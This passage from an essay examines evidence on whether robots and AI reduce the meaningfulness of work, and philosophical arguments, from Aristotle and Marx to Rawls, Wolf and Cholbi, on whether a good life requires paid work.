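The conclusion that welfare falls also depends on a value judgement. According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that an honest demonstration would correct. If the translator wrongly thinks no software can match her, then on Gans's accounting she is worse off once she learns the truth. People who see little value in a sense of purpose that rests on a mistake will not count this as much of a loss.

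### Robots in European workplaces

As robots spread through European industries, workers found their work slightly less meaningful and felt they had less autonomy. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined surveys of workers with data on robots in 14 industries across 20 countries from 2005 to 2021. To help determine whether robots caused these changes, the study used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the part of robot growth that some outside influence explains. The method works if that influence affects workers' sense of meaning only through the growth in robots.

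Doubling robotisation lowered the meaningfulness of work by 0.9 percent and autonomy by 1 percent, according to HCAMag's *Robots reduce meaningfulness, autonomy*. For someone who rates the meaningfulness of their work at 80 out of 100, that is a drop of less than one point.

According to SmarterArticles, the study found that robotisation increased by an average of 389 percent between 2005 and 2020, with a corresponding 3.5 percent loss of meaningfulness. The 3.5 percent seems to come from counting a 0.9 percent loss for each increase equal to the 2005 level (3.89 × 0.9 ≈ 3.5). If each doubling causes a 0.9 percent loss instead, the total is only about 2.1 percent, because an increase of 389 percent is about 2.3 doublings. The largest loss HCAMag reports is an estimated 6.8 percent if the food and drink industry used robots as much as the car industry does.

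These results fit Gans's model but don't test it. In the model, work can lose meaning before anyone installs a machine, but these robots were already in use. A robot in use can change what workers do, for example by setting the pace of the line. Autonomy fell by about as much as meaningfulness, so workers may have found less meaning in their jobs because they had less control over them, not because they felt replaceable.

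A later version of the study, *Robots, meaning, and self-determination*, reports that robots harmed every aspect of work quality it measured except workers' sense of competence. It found no evidence that the effect on meaningfulness depended on a worker's skills, education, age or gender, or on how routine or cognitive the tasks were. If feeling replaceable were the main cause, we might expect skilled workers to lose more meaning, since they had more reason to think nobody else could do their job. But the average effect was so small that such differences would be hard to detect.

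### Whether AI can do the tasks people enjoy

Robots mostly do physical work, while AI can do many of the tasks that people perform on a computer. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate such tasks on their value, their effect on wellbeing and how much they felt like pointless busywork. The study covered 171 tasks from 22 occupations and included only tasks that at least three workers knew very well.

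Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as exposed to AI if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents. Workers associated these tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks more with emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. This contradicts the idea that AI will mainly take over boring work, though Ranjit and colleagues say only that tasks linked to happiness or a sense of agency "may be" disproportionately exposed.

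The caution is justified because patents show what inventors have been working on, which can be quite different from what employers use. The researchers also extended their analysis to 10,131 tasks by having language models imitate the workers' ratings. The imitations agreed moderately to strongly with the human answers, but they did not come from people who do those tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* provides stronger support with its finding that, by 2023, less meaningful jobs were no longer the easiest to automate.

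Neither study shows that anyone's work has become less meaningful. A designer may enjoy sketching just as much once AI can sketch, because she likes the activity itself. She would lose that pleasure if her employer gave the sketching to AI and had her do invoices instead. Managers can avoid this harm more easily than the one in Gans's model, because they decide who does the sketching.

The best-known study of this kind of harm is unreliable. In a 2024 paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover more materials but left 82 percent of them less satisfied with their work. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had already been widely cited, so people still use its figures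 in arguments about AI and meaning. It provides no evidence either way about whether AI makes scientists less satisfied.

### Fear, overwork and burnout

People who find their work meaningful may respond to the threat of AI by working more. On 24 November 2026, the journal Frontiers in Public Health published a study of this response among 337 information and communication technology workers in China. Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026) reports that the workers rated their fear of being replaced by new technology, how meaningful their work was and their tendency to overwork. A month later they answered questions about burnout.

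Workers who were more afraid of replacement were more inclined to overwork, and this link was stronger among those who found their work more meaningful. Those who overworked also showed more signs of burnout a month later. The study can't establish that fear "drives" burnout through "defensive workaholism", as SmarterArticles claims. The researchers measured burnout only once, so they could not tell whether it had risen. A company in trouble could also make its staff fear for their jobs, work late and burn out, even if fear of AI itself had no effect.

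The result also doesn't fit Gans's model easily. If the threat of replacement removed meaning, we might expect frightened workers to care less about their work and put in less effort. Perhaps people who value their work try to prove that they still make a difference, and become discouraged only if they fail. To test this, a study would have to measure meaning repeatedly over a much longer period.

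Using evidence from Japan and instrumental variables, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*, estimated that anxiety about replacement by AI makes workers less engaged and their work less meaningful to them. But anxious workers may lose interest in a job simply because they don't expect to have it for long. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* argues for another possible mechanism, in which the risk of replacement threatens people's occupational identity, so they are no longer sure what it means to be, say, a translator.

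Researchers could separate these explanations by studying people who are hard to fire, such as tenured professors or some civil servants, because they have little reason to fear for their wages. If their work lost meaning as soon as AI could do it, fear of unemployment would be an unlikely cause, and the case for Gans's model would be much stronger.

### AI that removes drudgery

AI can also make work easier to bear. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a review of 43 studies, found that AI which reduces paperwork and workload is generally linked to lower burnout. Other uses of AI were linked to more strain. In one of the studies, workers who found AI stressful to use were more exhausted, while those with higher "AI efficacy", roughly their confidence in using it, were less exhausted. Most of the relevant studies were observational, so part of the pattern may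 be that exhausted people find any new software harder to cope with.

The lower burnout is compatible with Gans's model, although it does not necessarily mean that people find more meaning in their work. A doctor who spends her evenings typing up notes probably gets little satisfaction from knowing that the typing depends on her. If software does it, she loses almost no meaning and gains time for her patients, but her employer might fill that time with more appointments.

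Management seems to matter in other workplaces too. Gallup surveyed US employees in four waves between 2023 and early 2026 and found that using AI increased people's anxiety about losing their jobs, except where management practices were well structured. Greater anxiety went with lower job satisfaction, more burnout and more interest in finding another job. Good management may protect people from this anxiety, but well-managed firms may also be more successful, so their employees may have less to fear. According to Kommersant, the Chinese study recommends that employers explain in advance how AI will change people's tasks, help them learn new skills and set rules for contact outside working hours. These suggestions are sensible, but the study did not test them.

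The design of the software may matter as well. Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers and found that they aimed to make AI systems polite, strict and imaginative, while workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. Workers often felt that the developers' choices made the systems rigid or harder to use. But these answers describe preferences, so they can't show that a more straightforward assistant would make anyone's job more satisfying.

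Earlier research that Ranjit and colleagues review suggests that workers are willing to give AI repetitive digital tasks but want to keep those that involve judgement, coordination or contact with people. A firm could respect this by letting each worker choose which tasks to hand over. That would protect a designer who enjoys sketching for its own sake, but it would do less for one who valued sketching because nobody else could do it, since she would know that the software could do it too.

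## Arguments that a good life needs work

Surveys can measure whether a designer finds less meaning in her work once software can sketch, but not whether her life would be worse with no work at all. A man who contentedly watches television for 40 years may report a strong sense of purpose and still have missed something important, and philosophers disagree about whether that something is work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* attributes part of the recent interest in the subject to a perception that work is in crisis, because automation seems likely to eliminate jobs and people seem less and less satisfied with the ones they have.

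Most arguments that a good life needs work have roughly this form:

1. Work supplies a certain good, such as self-respect.
2. A life without that good lacks meaning.
3. People can get that good only by working.
4. Therefore a meaningful life needs work.

A reader can test an argument that a good life needs work by asking what benefit work provides, whether a meaningful life requires that benefit, and whether only a paid job can provide it or another suitable activity would do. The last question matters most for AI, because people who lose their jobs to it can still do other things. A machinist replaced by a machine, for example, can still coach the town's young footballers. If coaching gives him the same benefit, the argument gives him no reason to want his job back, though he may still need the wage.

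### What counts as work

An argument that people need work may not show that they need jobs, because it may count unpaid activities as work. *Conceptualising Meaningful Work as a Fundamental Human Need* uses "work" for all activities that help to sustain social cooperation, whether or not they are paid. Clark (2017), in *Good work*, defines it as necessary productive activity. On either definition, a father who cooks for his children is working. A life without any such activity might well not be a good one, but that would not show that the father needs a paid job.

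The philosopher Hannah Arendt divided human activity more finely in *The Human Condition* (1958):

- *Labour* meets the needs of the body and never ends, like cooking and cleaning.
- *Work* makes lasting things, such as a table or a house.
- *Action* is what people do when they speak and act among others, start something new and show who they are.

In Arendt's terms, a machinist works when he builds a cabinet and acts when he speaks at a public meeting against the closure of his factory. Arendt thought that modern societies had come to treat almost every activity as labour, a way of making a living. She therefore feared that automation would free people from labour when they no longer knew of anything better to do with their freedom. She wrote of this prospect, a society of labourers without labour, "Surely, nothing could be worse."

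Arendt's worry is close to the present-day fear about AI, but it doesn't imply that a good life needs a job. If people rediscovered politics and craft, her reason for dreading automation would disappear. Her categories are also a doubtful guide to what is worth doing. She would count feeding a child as labour because the child will be hungry again tomorrow, but raising a child also shapes a person who may outlast the durable objects she classes as work.

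### Work as a calling

The idea that everyone has a duty to work, whether or not they need the money, owes much to the Protestant Reformation. The sociologist Max Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, traced it to Martin Luther's concept of a calling, a task that God sets each person. Luther came to believe that people please God by fulfilling the duties of their position in the world, and that monks who withdraw from those duties are selfish. It followed that every legitimate calling is worth the same to God, so a ploughman's work is as holy as a bishop's. But Luther thought that people should stay in the position God had given them.

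Calvinists had a different reason to work. They believed that the world existed for God's glory and that useful labour in a well-ordered society increased that glory. They also believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing anyone did could change this. Puritans came to see steady work in a calling as the surest evidence of genuine faith, so it could reassure believers who were anxious about their salvation.

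Weber contrasts the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas with Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century Puritan minister. Aquinas thought labour was necessary only to maintain the individual and the community, and he ranked contemplation higher. Since he held that someone who could live on his possessions had no duty to work, he would have told the machinist that a guaranteed income removed that duty. Baxter held that God commands even the rich to work, so he would have told the machinist to find another calling, preferably a more useful one.

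Baxter came closer than Luther to requiring something like a regular job. He warned that people without a fixed calling work only irregularly and waste much of their time, which resembles Jahoda's point that a job gives structure to the day. He also thought that a Christian who could lawfully earn more in another way should do so, because God must have had a purpose in showing him the opportunity. Even so, a calling is good because it serves God, and a person can serve God without a wage.

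The obvious objection is that people who don't believe in God have no reason to accept the argument. Weber thought the sense of a duty to work had outlived the faith behind it, "like the ghost of dead religious beliefs". This could explain why an atheist feels guilty about being unemployed, but it would not show that he has done anything wrong.

A defender can reply that an idea's religious origin does not make it false. Luther also had an argument that needs less theology. He thought that under the division of labour everyone works for others, so labour expresses brotherly love. Weber called this naive, and a baker may care only about his takings. But his customers still get their bread, and a baker who does care about them has a reason to value his work that doesn't depend on God.

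*Protestant Ethic, The* reports that critics have attacked Weber's book ever since it appeared. Much of that dispute is about whether Protestantism helped produce modern capitalism. Someone can reject Weber's history and still believe in callings.

### Catholic teaching on work and machines

In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II gave a religious argument based less on duty than on what work does for the worker. He argued that God made human beings in his image and told them to subdue the earth, which they do by working. Work uses the abilities that make them persons, such as planning and deciding for themselves, so people who work change nature and also become "more a human being".

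John Paul II argued that the worth of work depends mainly on the person doing it, not on the kind of task. He pointed out that Jesus spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench, although the ancient world had thought manual labour unworthy of free men, and concluded that work exists "for man", and not man "for work". He judged technology by the same standard. It is an ally when it makes work easier and better, but it can become almost an enemy when it takes away people's jobs, satisfaction or responsibility, or makes them its slaves.

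If dignity comes from being a person, an unemployed person has just as much of it as anyone else. John Paul II would have agreed, because he thought that work expresses and increases a dignity people already have. But then he also needs the premise that people can't develop fully without work, which is hard to accept about a woman too ill to work. A defender could say that whatever she still does for others counts as work, since John Paul II defined the word very broadly. That definition makes the premise more plausible but less relevant to jobs.

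His own remarks on families show that fulfilling work can be unpaid. He called unemployment an evil in all cases and said society must support the unemployed because they have a right to subsistence. Yet he counted running a home and raising children as work, and wanted wages or grants to let mothers devote themselves to it. He connected this role with women's nature. Readers who reject that idea have even more reason to ask why the machinist could not find the same fulfilment in raising his daughters on a guaranteed income.

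In 2026 Leo XIV wrote an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. John Paul II wrote *Laborem Exercens* for the ninetieth anniversary of the same letter. The date of *Magnifica Humanitas* thus links it to a line of Church teaching that began with factory labour.

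### Work as the expression of human powers

Karl Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, also thought that people express their nature by making things, but he believed that the jobs of his time prevented it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Free, conscious activity is what distinguishes human beings from other animals.
2. People exercise this ability above all when they make things. Bees and beavers build only what they and their young immediately need, while humans also make things for the sake of beauty.
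3. People who can't produce freely are cut off from their own nature.
4. Wage labour is not free, because workers do it only to stay alive.

Marx called the result alienation and described four forms of it. The product belongs to the factory's owner and makes him more powerful. The work itself is forced, so the worker feels at home only when he is not working. His distinctively human ability becomes only a means of survival. Finally, he becomes estranged from other people, whom he sees only through their roles in this system.

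On this argument, a good life needs productive activity but not a wage. Marx wrote that man "only truly produces in freedom" from physical need. A machinist with a secure income and a home workshop might therefore be the first in his family to work in Marx's full sense. Marx did not expect privately owned machines to bring this freedom. He observed that they drove some workers back into cruder kinds of labour and turned the rest into machines.

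Marx's picture of wage labour was too bleak for many present-day jobs. He claimed that people avoid it "like the plague" as soon as nothing forces them to do it. That does not fit the lottery winners who kept their jobs or the refugees in Bangladesh who worked without pay. A Marxist could answer that these people had unusually good jobs or no better way to spend their time.

A more serious problem is that an activity isn't good for humans just because it is distinctive of them. Only humans run casinos, for example, but nobody thinks a good life requires running one. Clark offers a better foundation by arguing that a good life consists in developing human capacities through practice. He discusses three, which make us "passionate choosers, skilled makers, and social negotiators". Work can develop all three, though he also regards it as a deep threat to human flourishing. It's less clear that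 only work can develop them, since someone who restores old boats with friends also has to choose, make and negotiate.

### Self-realisation through difficult tasks

The philosopher Jon Elster rebuilt Marx's argument in *Self-Realization in Work and Politics* (1986) using much less theory about human nature. He defined self-realisation as developing one's abilities freely and using them in ways that others can see and judge. He thought it was a better basis for a good life than consumption because the pleasure of consumption tends to fade with repetition, while a difficult activity becomes more rewarding as people get better at it.

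Suppose somebody gets 5, 4, 3 and 3 units of enjoyment from four successive months of watching films, but −4, 2, 8 and 12 from learning the cello. The cello gives more enjoyment in total, 18 units against 15, but anyone who judges by the first month will give it up. Elster recognised that short-sightedness and fear of failure keep people from attempting things they would come to love. The task must also have the right difficulty, because people get bored if it is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard.

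Shared tasks can bring further rewards. A cellist in an orchestra helps make music she could not make alone, and the other players can hear whether she has improved. But members of a group can also leave the effort to others.

None of this requires pay, and Elster's examples of self-realisation include chess and political debate as well as skilled work. The best argument for jobs is that they can keep people going through the unpleasant first month. An apprentice who would have given up an equally difficult hobby may continue because he has a contract and a foreman. But a patient teacher or a demanding orchestra can have the same effect, and among jobs, only challenging ones have this advantage.

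### Self-respect and autonomy

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs, whatever else they want. He defined self-respect as a person's sense that their plans are worth carrying out and confidence that they can do so. Rawls later wrote that a lack of opportunity for meaningful work destroys people's self-respect and sense of belonging to society. He wanted the government to act as employer of last resort.

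Rawls's own account of self-respect weakens this case for jobs. He thought that people normally have enough support for their self-respect if they belong to at least one association whose members value what they do. For the machinist, the football club could be that association. A defender of the case for jobs can reply that the club's respect may not be enough in a society that looks down on people without jobs. This is plausible today but would be less so if few people had jobs.

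Elster also argued, in a later essay on the right to work, that a job the government creates only to give somebody self-respect will fail to do so, because self-respect depends on doing something that other people want. Participants in the Gramatneusiedl job guarantee did feel more social recognition, but much of their work was useful, so the result doesn't refute his argument.

Rawls also believed that a just society could offer everyone meaningful work, meaning varied tasks without servile dependence or deadening routine. Boncheva (2024) objects that every society contains unskilled work that somebody has to do. If a town needs 100 people to clean its drains, it cannot offer all of them more interesting jobs at once. It could share out the cleaning so that nobody does it all day, or leave it to machines. Automation could therefore help a society offer everyone meaningful work, but only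 if it takes over dull jobs like drain cleaning before more interesting ones like teaching.

Schwartz (1982), in *Meaningful Work*, focused on what dull jobs do to people's minds. She began with Adam Smith's pin factory, where making a pin took eighteen operations and many workers repeated just one. She argued that assembly lines and checkout counters offer similar work today. Autonomous people form their own aims, work out how to achieve them and change their minds when they learn something new. In Schwartz's view, people who spend years carrying out other people's instructions lose the ability to do this, even in their free time.

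Cohen (2020) describes such a job at a factory where each task took 25 to 30 seconds, so an operator could repeat the same steps about a thousand times in an eight-hour shift. A fixture held the device in place and a conveyor set the pace. Researchers asked an operator who had learned the job in 15 minutes and stayed for over a year whether he was proud of it. He replied, "Why would I have a sense of pride?"

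There is some evidence that dull work affects the rest of life. *Contributive Justice* cites research by Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler suggesting that people who do dull work for a long time also tend to choose undemanding leisure activities. Cause could run in either direction, since people who dislike mental effort may also prefer undemanding jobs. But if Schwartz is right, telling the operator to find his purpose after work doesn't solve the problem, because the job may have made him less able to look for it.

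Her argument supports making jobs better, but it does not show that people need jobs. If a machine took over the operator's task and he received a secure income, he might have more chances to make his own plans. Dull work is therefore a problem for anyone who praises work in general. Most defenders of work would reply that they are describing what work can be, and that the operator's job fails by their standard. This is reasonable, but it means their arguments give him no reason to regret losing that job, apart from his pay and perhaps his workmates.

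### Excellence, contribution, community and recognition

Gheaus and Herzog's *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016) bases its argument on four goods that people seek in work besides pay. It shows with examples that each can exist without at least some of the others. The unpaid alternatives in the table are additional examples.

| Good | Someone who has it but lacks others | Unpaid alternative |
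|---|---|---|
| Excellence | The young Marx, lonely and unrecognised, struggling with difficult ideas | Mastering an instrument |
| Social contribution | A lonely gravedigger who knows her work is necessary | Nursing a sick parent |
| Community | Workers who enjoy making cheap ornaments together | Singing in a choir |
| Social recognition | A lonely comedian who tells sexist jokes he doesn't find very funny | Leading a local charity |

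Carers and volunteers can get the same goods without a wage (see the third column). Gheaus and Herzog accept this, but they call paid work a "privileged context" for these goods, mainly because it takes up so much of people's time. A single mother who works 40 hours a week and looks after two children may have no evenings left for a choir, so if she doesn't find community at work, she may not find it at all.

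Gheaus and Herzog conclude that because most people have to work and money can't buy these goods, a society treats workers unjustly if their jobs leave them no chance to obtain the goods either at work or elsewhere. They argue that as long as people have little free time, society should also fairly distribute opportunities to find these goods in paid work. They acknowledge that shorter hours or a basic income would weaken this case, so their argument gives little support to the claim that people would still need jobs if AI made everyone rich and gave them plenty of free time.

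Critics have attacked even the claim about justice. Libertarians argue that in a free market, someone who values community can choose a friendlier job at lower pay. Gheaus and Herzog reply that many people have no such choice, and that the worst-paid jobs are often the worst in other ways too. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that a right to meaningful work unfairly favours people who want satisfaction from their jobs over those who would prefer something else, such as more leisure. He later changed his mind. Gheaus and Herzog add that existing labour markets already favour people who care mainly about money.

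*Good Work* criticises the list for treating social contribution as only one of four goods. It argues that doing good for others may be enough to make work a real good in someone's life, provided that the work is not otherwise bad and the person cares about contributing. It adds that most people who want to realise themselves specifically at work also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. This explains why the gravedigger's job can be worth doing although it is lonely and takes little skill. The unpaid carer also becomes an even harder case for anyone who thinks a good life needs a job, because few people do more for others than she does.

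Defenders of paid work can answer that society rarely gives carers the recognition it gives salaried workers, and that many people value their jobs mainly for status or companionship. But this lack of recognition is at least as good a reason to respect carers more as to find them jobs.

Another defence starts from the idea of a practice, an activity with its own standards and rewards. Humanum Review's *what constitutes good work*, a review of the political theorist Russell Muirhead's book on work, contrasts these internal goods with external ones such as money. A carpenter can earn money in many ways, but only carpentry gives her the satisfaction of a well-made joint. Muirhead uses this contrast to oppose the view that wanting to work is just one personal preference among others, a view the review attributes to supporters of a universal income. His reply shows that money can't replace what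 the carpenter loses if she gives up carpentry, but she could keep doing it at home without pay.

### Loving something worth loving

Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives a theory of meaning that makes no special mention of jobs. On her account, meaning "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when people actively engage with something they love and that is worth loving. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who lives only for her goldfish may be perfectly happy, but Wolf doubts that her life is very meaningful. Someone who does valuable work without caring about it also lacks meaning.

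| Person | Loves the activity | The activity has real worth | Meaningful on Wolf's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse devoted to her patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bored operator who assembles heart monitors | No | Yes | No |
| Keen designer of slot machines that exploit addicts | Yes | No | No |
| Retired nurse who sits with dying patients unpaid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is hard to say how many jobs pass this test. Surveys such as Jacobs's measure what workers value and whether they are satisfied, but not whether they love the work or whether it is worth doing. Some people probably enjoy work that harms society, such as the kind of financial speculation Gheaus and Herzog mention.

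Critics of Wolf usually object that nobody has the authority to decide what has real worth. She agrees that no group of experts does, but replies that people can still be wrong about it. The slot machine designer may realise at 60 that he spent his career harming people. It would hardly comfort him to hear that his career was meaningful because he enjoyed it.

If Wolf is right, a job is one good way to find meaning, but a life can be meaningful without one. Losing her job would still be a serious loss for the nurse if it separated her from the patients she loves. The operator, who never loved the work, would lose income and perhaps company.

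### Work as the basis of social life

In *The Case for Work* (2024), the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty defends a social role for work that theories about one person's life can easily miss. He rejects the post-work view that a society in which few people need paid work could be as good as ours or better. He argues that societies exist only because people cooperate to meet each other's needs, and that most adults learn to do this at work. A worker has to deal with materials that are hard to work with, shared standards and colleagues she did not choose. Because work shapes people so deeply, good work is valuable and bad work is harmful. Deranty therefore proposes organising work better rather than escaping from it.

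One objection is that a society's need for human work depends on its technology. If machines could grow the food, repair the power stations and nurse the sick, people would no longer have to cooperate to survive. Deranty could reply that people would still have to decide together what the machines should do, and that no society has come close to automating care. But that could change, and making decisions together is closer to what Arendt called action, which nobody needs a job to do.

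Another objection is that people also learn to cooperate in families, schools and sports teams. The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, whom Gheaus and Herzog quote, regards the workplace as the most important place where adults cooperate outside the family. Colleagues, unlike friends, also have to get along. If the machinist falls out with another coach, he can stop going to the football club, but at the factory he had to keep working beside people whose politics he hated. A society without workplaces might lose much of its practice in this kind of tolerance.

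The machinist had to get along with his colleagues because others depended on the work and he could not easily leave. A wage is one way to create such a commitment, but there are others. Members of a volunteer lifeboat crew have to go out in bad weather with whoever else is on call, including people they dislike.

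## Arguments that purpose does not need paid work

Members of a volunteer lifeboat crew get skill, company and responsibility without a wage. Critics of paid work think most people could find what they value in their jobs in similar ways, and some critics go further. They make three separate claims:

- People can get the goods of work elsewhere.
- People want to work because their society demands it.
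- Life without work would be better than life with it.

None of these claims implies the others. If the machinist finds as much purpose in coaching as he found in the factory, the first claim is true of him, but he is no better off than before. A woman may love the piano only because her parents made her practise, but that does not make playing it a waste of her time.

### Aristotle on leisure

Aristotle, in *Politics*, held that "leisure is better than occupation and is its end". He reasoned that a busy person is still trying to get something he lacks, while happiness is an end in itself. He distinguished leisure from amusement, which he thought people need mainly as a medicine when they are working hard and which could not be the purpose of life. He wanted children to learn music partly so that they could use their leisure well as adults. By this standard, a machinist who lives on a guaranteed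 income and spends his days watching television has free time but is not using it well.

Aristotle also thought that paid employments "absorb and degrade the mind". He said the same activity could be fit for a free man if he did it for himself, for his friends or for the sake of excellence, but servile if he did it for others. Few people would now accept this, because it makes a nurse's care for strangers look worse than her care for friends.

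Aristotle's free citizens had leisure because slaves worked for them. In a passage that Classical Wisdom reproduces, he wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines now weave, so leisure for some no longer has to depend on forced labour by others. But his ideal of leisure is still hard to live up to, since many people would rather be amused than study music.

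### Keynes and Russell on shorter hours

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people might then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

A 2014 Project Syndicate commentary noted that developed countries were already about as rich as Keynes had expected, but that people with jobs still worked about 40 hours a week on average, more than he had predicted. Hours had not fallen since the early 1980s.

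Suppose people once worked 48 hours a week and now produce eight times as much per hour. They could work 15 hours for two and a half times their old income, or 40 hours for almost seven times. Keynes expected them to choose something like the first option, but he recognised that they might not, because the desire to be better off than their neighbours may be insatiable. A family that wants a house on the best street has to outbid other families however rich everyone becomes. Many workers also have little choice, because few employers offer well-paid jobs for 15 hours a week.

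Keynes worried that people would not know how to use their leisure. This remains largely untested, because so few people have had as much leisure as he expected. He thought they could learn to use it, but that for many ages everybody would "need to do some work if he is to be contented". He believed three hours a day, much less than people work now, would be enough for most.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar proposal in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*. He imagines an invention that lets workers make pins twice as fast, when pins are already so cheap that hardly anyone will buy more. If 100 people worked eight hours a day before, they could all now work four. Instead, half of them lose their jobs and the other half still work eight hours. The total amount of leisure is the same either way, but in the second case it makes people miserable. The example depends on nobody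 wanting more pins and on the 50 unemployed workers not finding other jobs. By contrast, the spread of cash machines did not reduce the number of American bank tellers.

Russell admitted that someone who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly becomes idle. He blamed this on the long hours, arguing that tired people want passive entertainment and that nobody has taught them to enjoy anything else. He therefore wanted more education as well as a four-hour day. But he did not want to abolish work, because he thought people who consume what others produce should give something in return.

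### Finding the goods of work elsewhere

The philosopher John Danaher comes closer to arguing for a life with no paid work. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he sets aside the question of income and asks what people would do with their lives. He defines work as using a skill for economic reward. His main argument, which Scripter quotes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), is that nothing about work in this sense makes it the only way to achieve excellence, contribute to society, or gain community and status. People already get these goods from hobbies and volunteering. He thinks they don't do so more often because they have to spend their time earning a living.

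This is convincing for one person but less so for a whole town. The machinist can coach football because the club needs a coach. If 1,000 of his colleagues lost their jobs and the town's clubs had places for 60 coaches, most of them would have to do something else. All 1,000 could learn an instrument or join a choir, so excellence and community are fairly easy to provide for everyone. Contribution and status are harder to provide because they depend on other people needing or admiring what someone does.

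In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, Danaher considers the hikikomori, people in Japan who withdraw from society, often into their own rooms. He acknowledges that many people see this as a serious mental health condition, but argues that withdrawing from the demands of economic life, as a general idea, could be a path to flourishing. The hikikomori are an awkward model because many also withdraw from their friends, and so lose the community that he says people can find outside work.

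The economist Daniel Susskind makes a more cautious argument in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023). He concludes that the link between work and meaning depends on the person, the job, the place and the time. He points out that ancient Thebes barred men from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years. A merchant there could hardly have seen his business as proof that he was a good citizen.

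Susskind adds that where work provides meaning, it is sufficient for finding it but not necessary. "Sufficient" seems too strong, since he also cites a finding that almost 40 percent of people in Britain think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world. His evidence supports the weaker conclusion that some people find meaning in work and others find it elsewhere, such as in caring for relatives.

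He also suggests that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which is now work. The people of Marienthal are evidence against this, because they spent most of their time idle and did not come to find idleness meaningful. But they had been unemployed for only about two years and lived in a country that still expected them to work.

Susskind separates the problem of replacing people's income from that of replacing the meaning they found in their jobs. A basic income and a job guarantee both address the loss of income, so he thinks the choice between them often rests on an unstated view about meaning. He quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that people could find a similar purpose in "pure redistribution, no matter the scale". Someone who thinks people could find purpose in unpaid activities has less reason to want a job guarantee.

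Many liberals want governments to stay neutral about what makes a life good. Susskind thinks this becomes impossible if the economy does not provide enough jobs. Suppose a machinist wants a job and his neighbour wants to paint. A basic income lets the neighbour paint, but it doesn't give the machinist a job. If the government instead pays only people who accept a guaranteed job, the neighbour has to give up painting time for the money. A government could offer both policies, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

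### Whether people want work only because they have to

People's wish to work is weaker evidence that work is good for them if they have never been able to consider anything else. The philosopher Michael Cholbi builds an argument on this point in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018), which starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he never liked grapes. The fox is right to give up, but he has no evidence that the grapes are bad.

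Philosophers call a preference adaptive if people have adjusted it to a limited set of options. That alone is harmless. If a woman's favourite café closes, she should stop planning to have lunch there. Cholbi thinks that a preference becomes suspect under three further conditions:

1. The person formed it under unjust conditions.
2. The alternatives seem unthinkable, at least for someone like them.
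3. The preference goes beyond, or even against, the person's own judgements about the details.

In a society that keeps women out of universities, for example, many women may say they do not want to study. That is not a good reason for a government to keep excluding them.

Cholbi argues that the desire to work is similar. Nearly everyone has to work to live decently, and many jobs combine poor pay with surveillance and little freedom. Refusing to work marks a person as deviant, so few people seriously consider it. Many workers want to work even though they dislike much of what it involves. A warehouse worker may complain about his hours, pay, supervisor and commute, and still say he can't imagine life without a job.

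Cholbi's evidence for this last condition is weak. He cites a 2008 survey in which 51 percent of American workers were satisfied with their jobs overall, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six aspects. Being very satisfied is a higher standard than being satisfied, and the six aspects were things like income, hours and pensions, not colleagues, skill or usefulness. The warehouse worker may want a job because of his friends on the night shift, which would be a good reason. Another survey Cholbi cites found that two thirds of American workers often worked at high speed or to tight deadlines, while four in five found their work meaningful in some way. A hospital nurse, for example, can easily work under that pressure and still find the work meaningful.

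One objection to Cholbi's argument is that it would discredit almost any desire. People also learn to want marriage, a house or children in societies that encourage these things and are unjust in many ways. Even the wish to stop working may be an adaptive preference, because a worker with an exhausting, badly paid job may come to think all work is like that.

Cholbi can reply that a desire is suspect only if it meets all of his conditions. A man who has seen friends live happily without marrying, and who likes most of what marriage involves, can still want to marry without his preference being suspect. This reply clears many ordinary desires of suspicion, but it also clears much of the desire to work. In Jacobs's survey, a majority of workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, so they could evidently imagine life without their job. Rohingya refugees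 in Bangladesh pose a further difficulty, because they could not legally take formal jobs, yet most were willing to work for nothing. If they had been like the fox, they would have decided that work was not worth having. They may have learned to value work before they fled, but their desire for it survived when they had no chance of satisfying it.

A better test would be whether people still want to work once they understand where that wish came from and have had a fair chance to try something else. The lottery winners who kept their jobs come close to passing this test, but they still lived among people who admire work.

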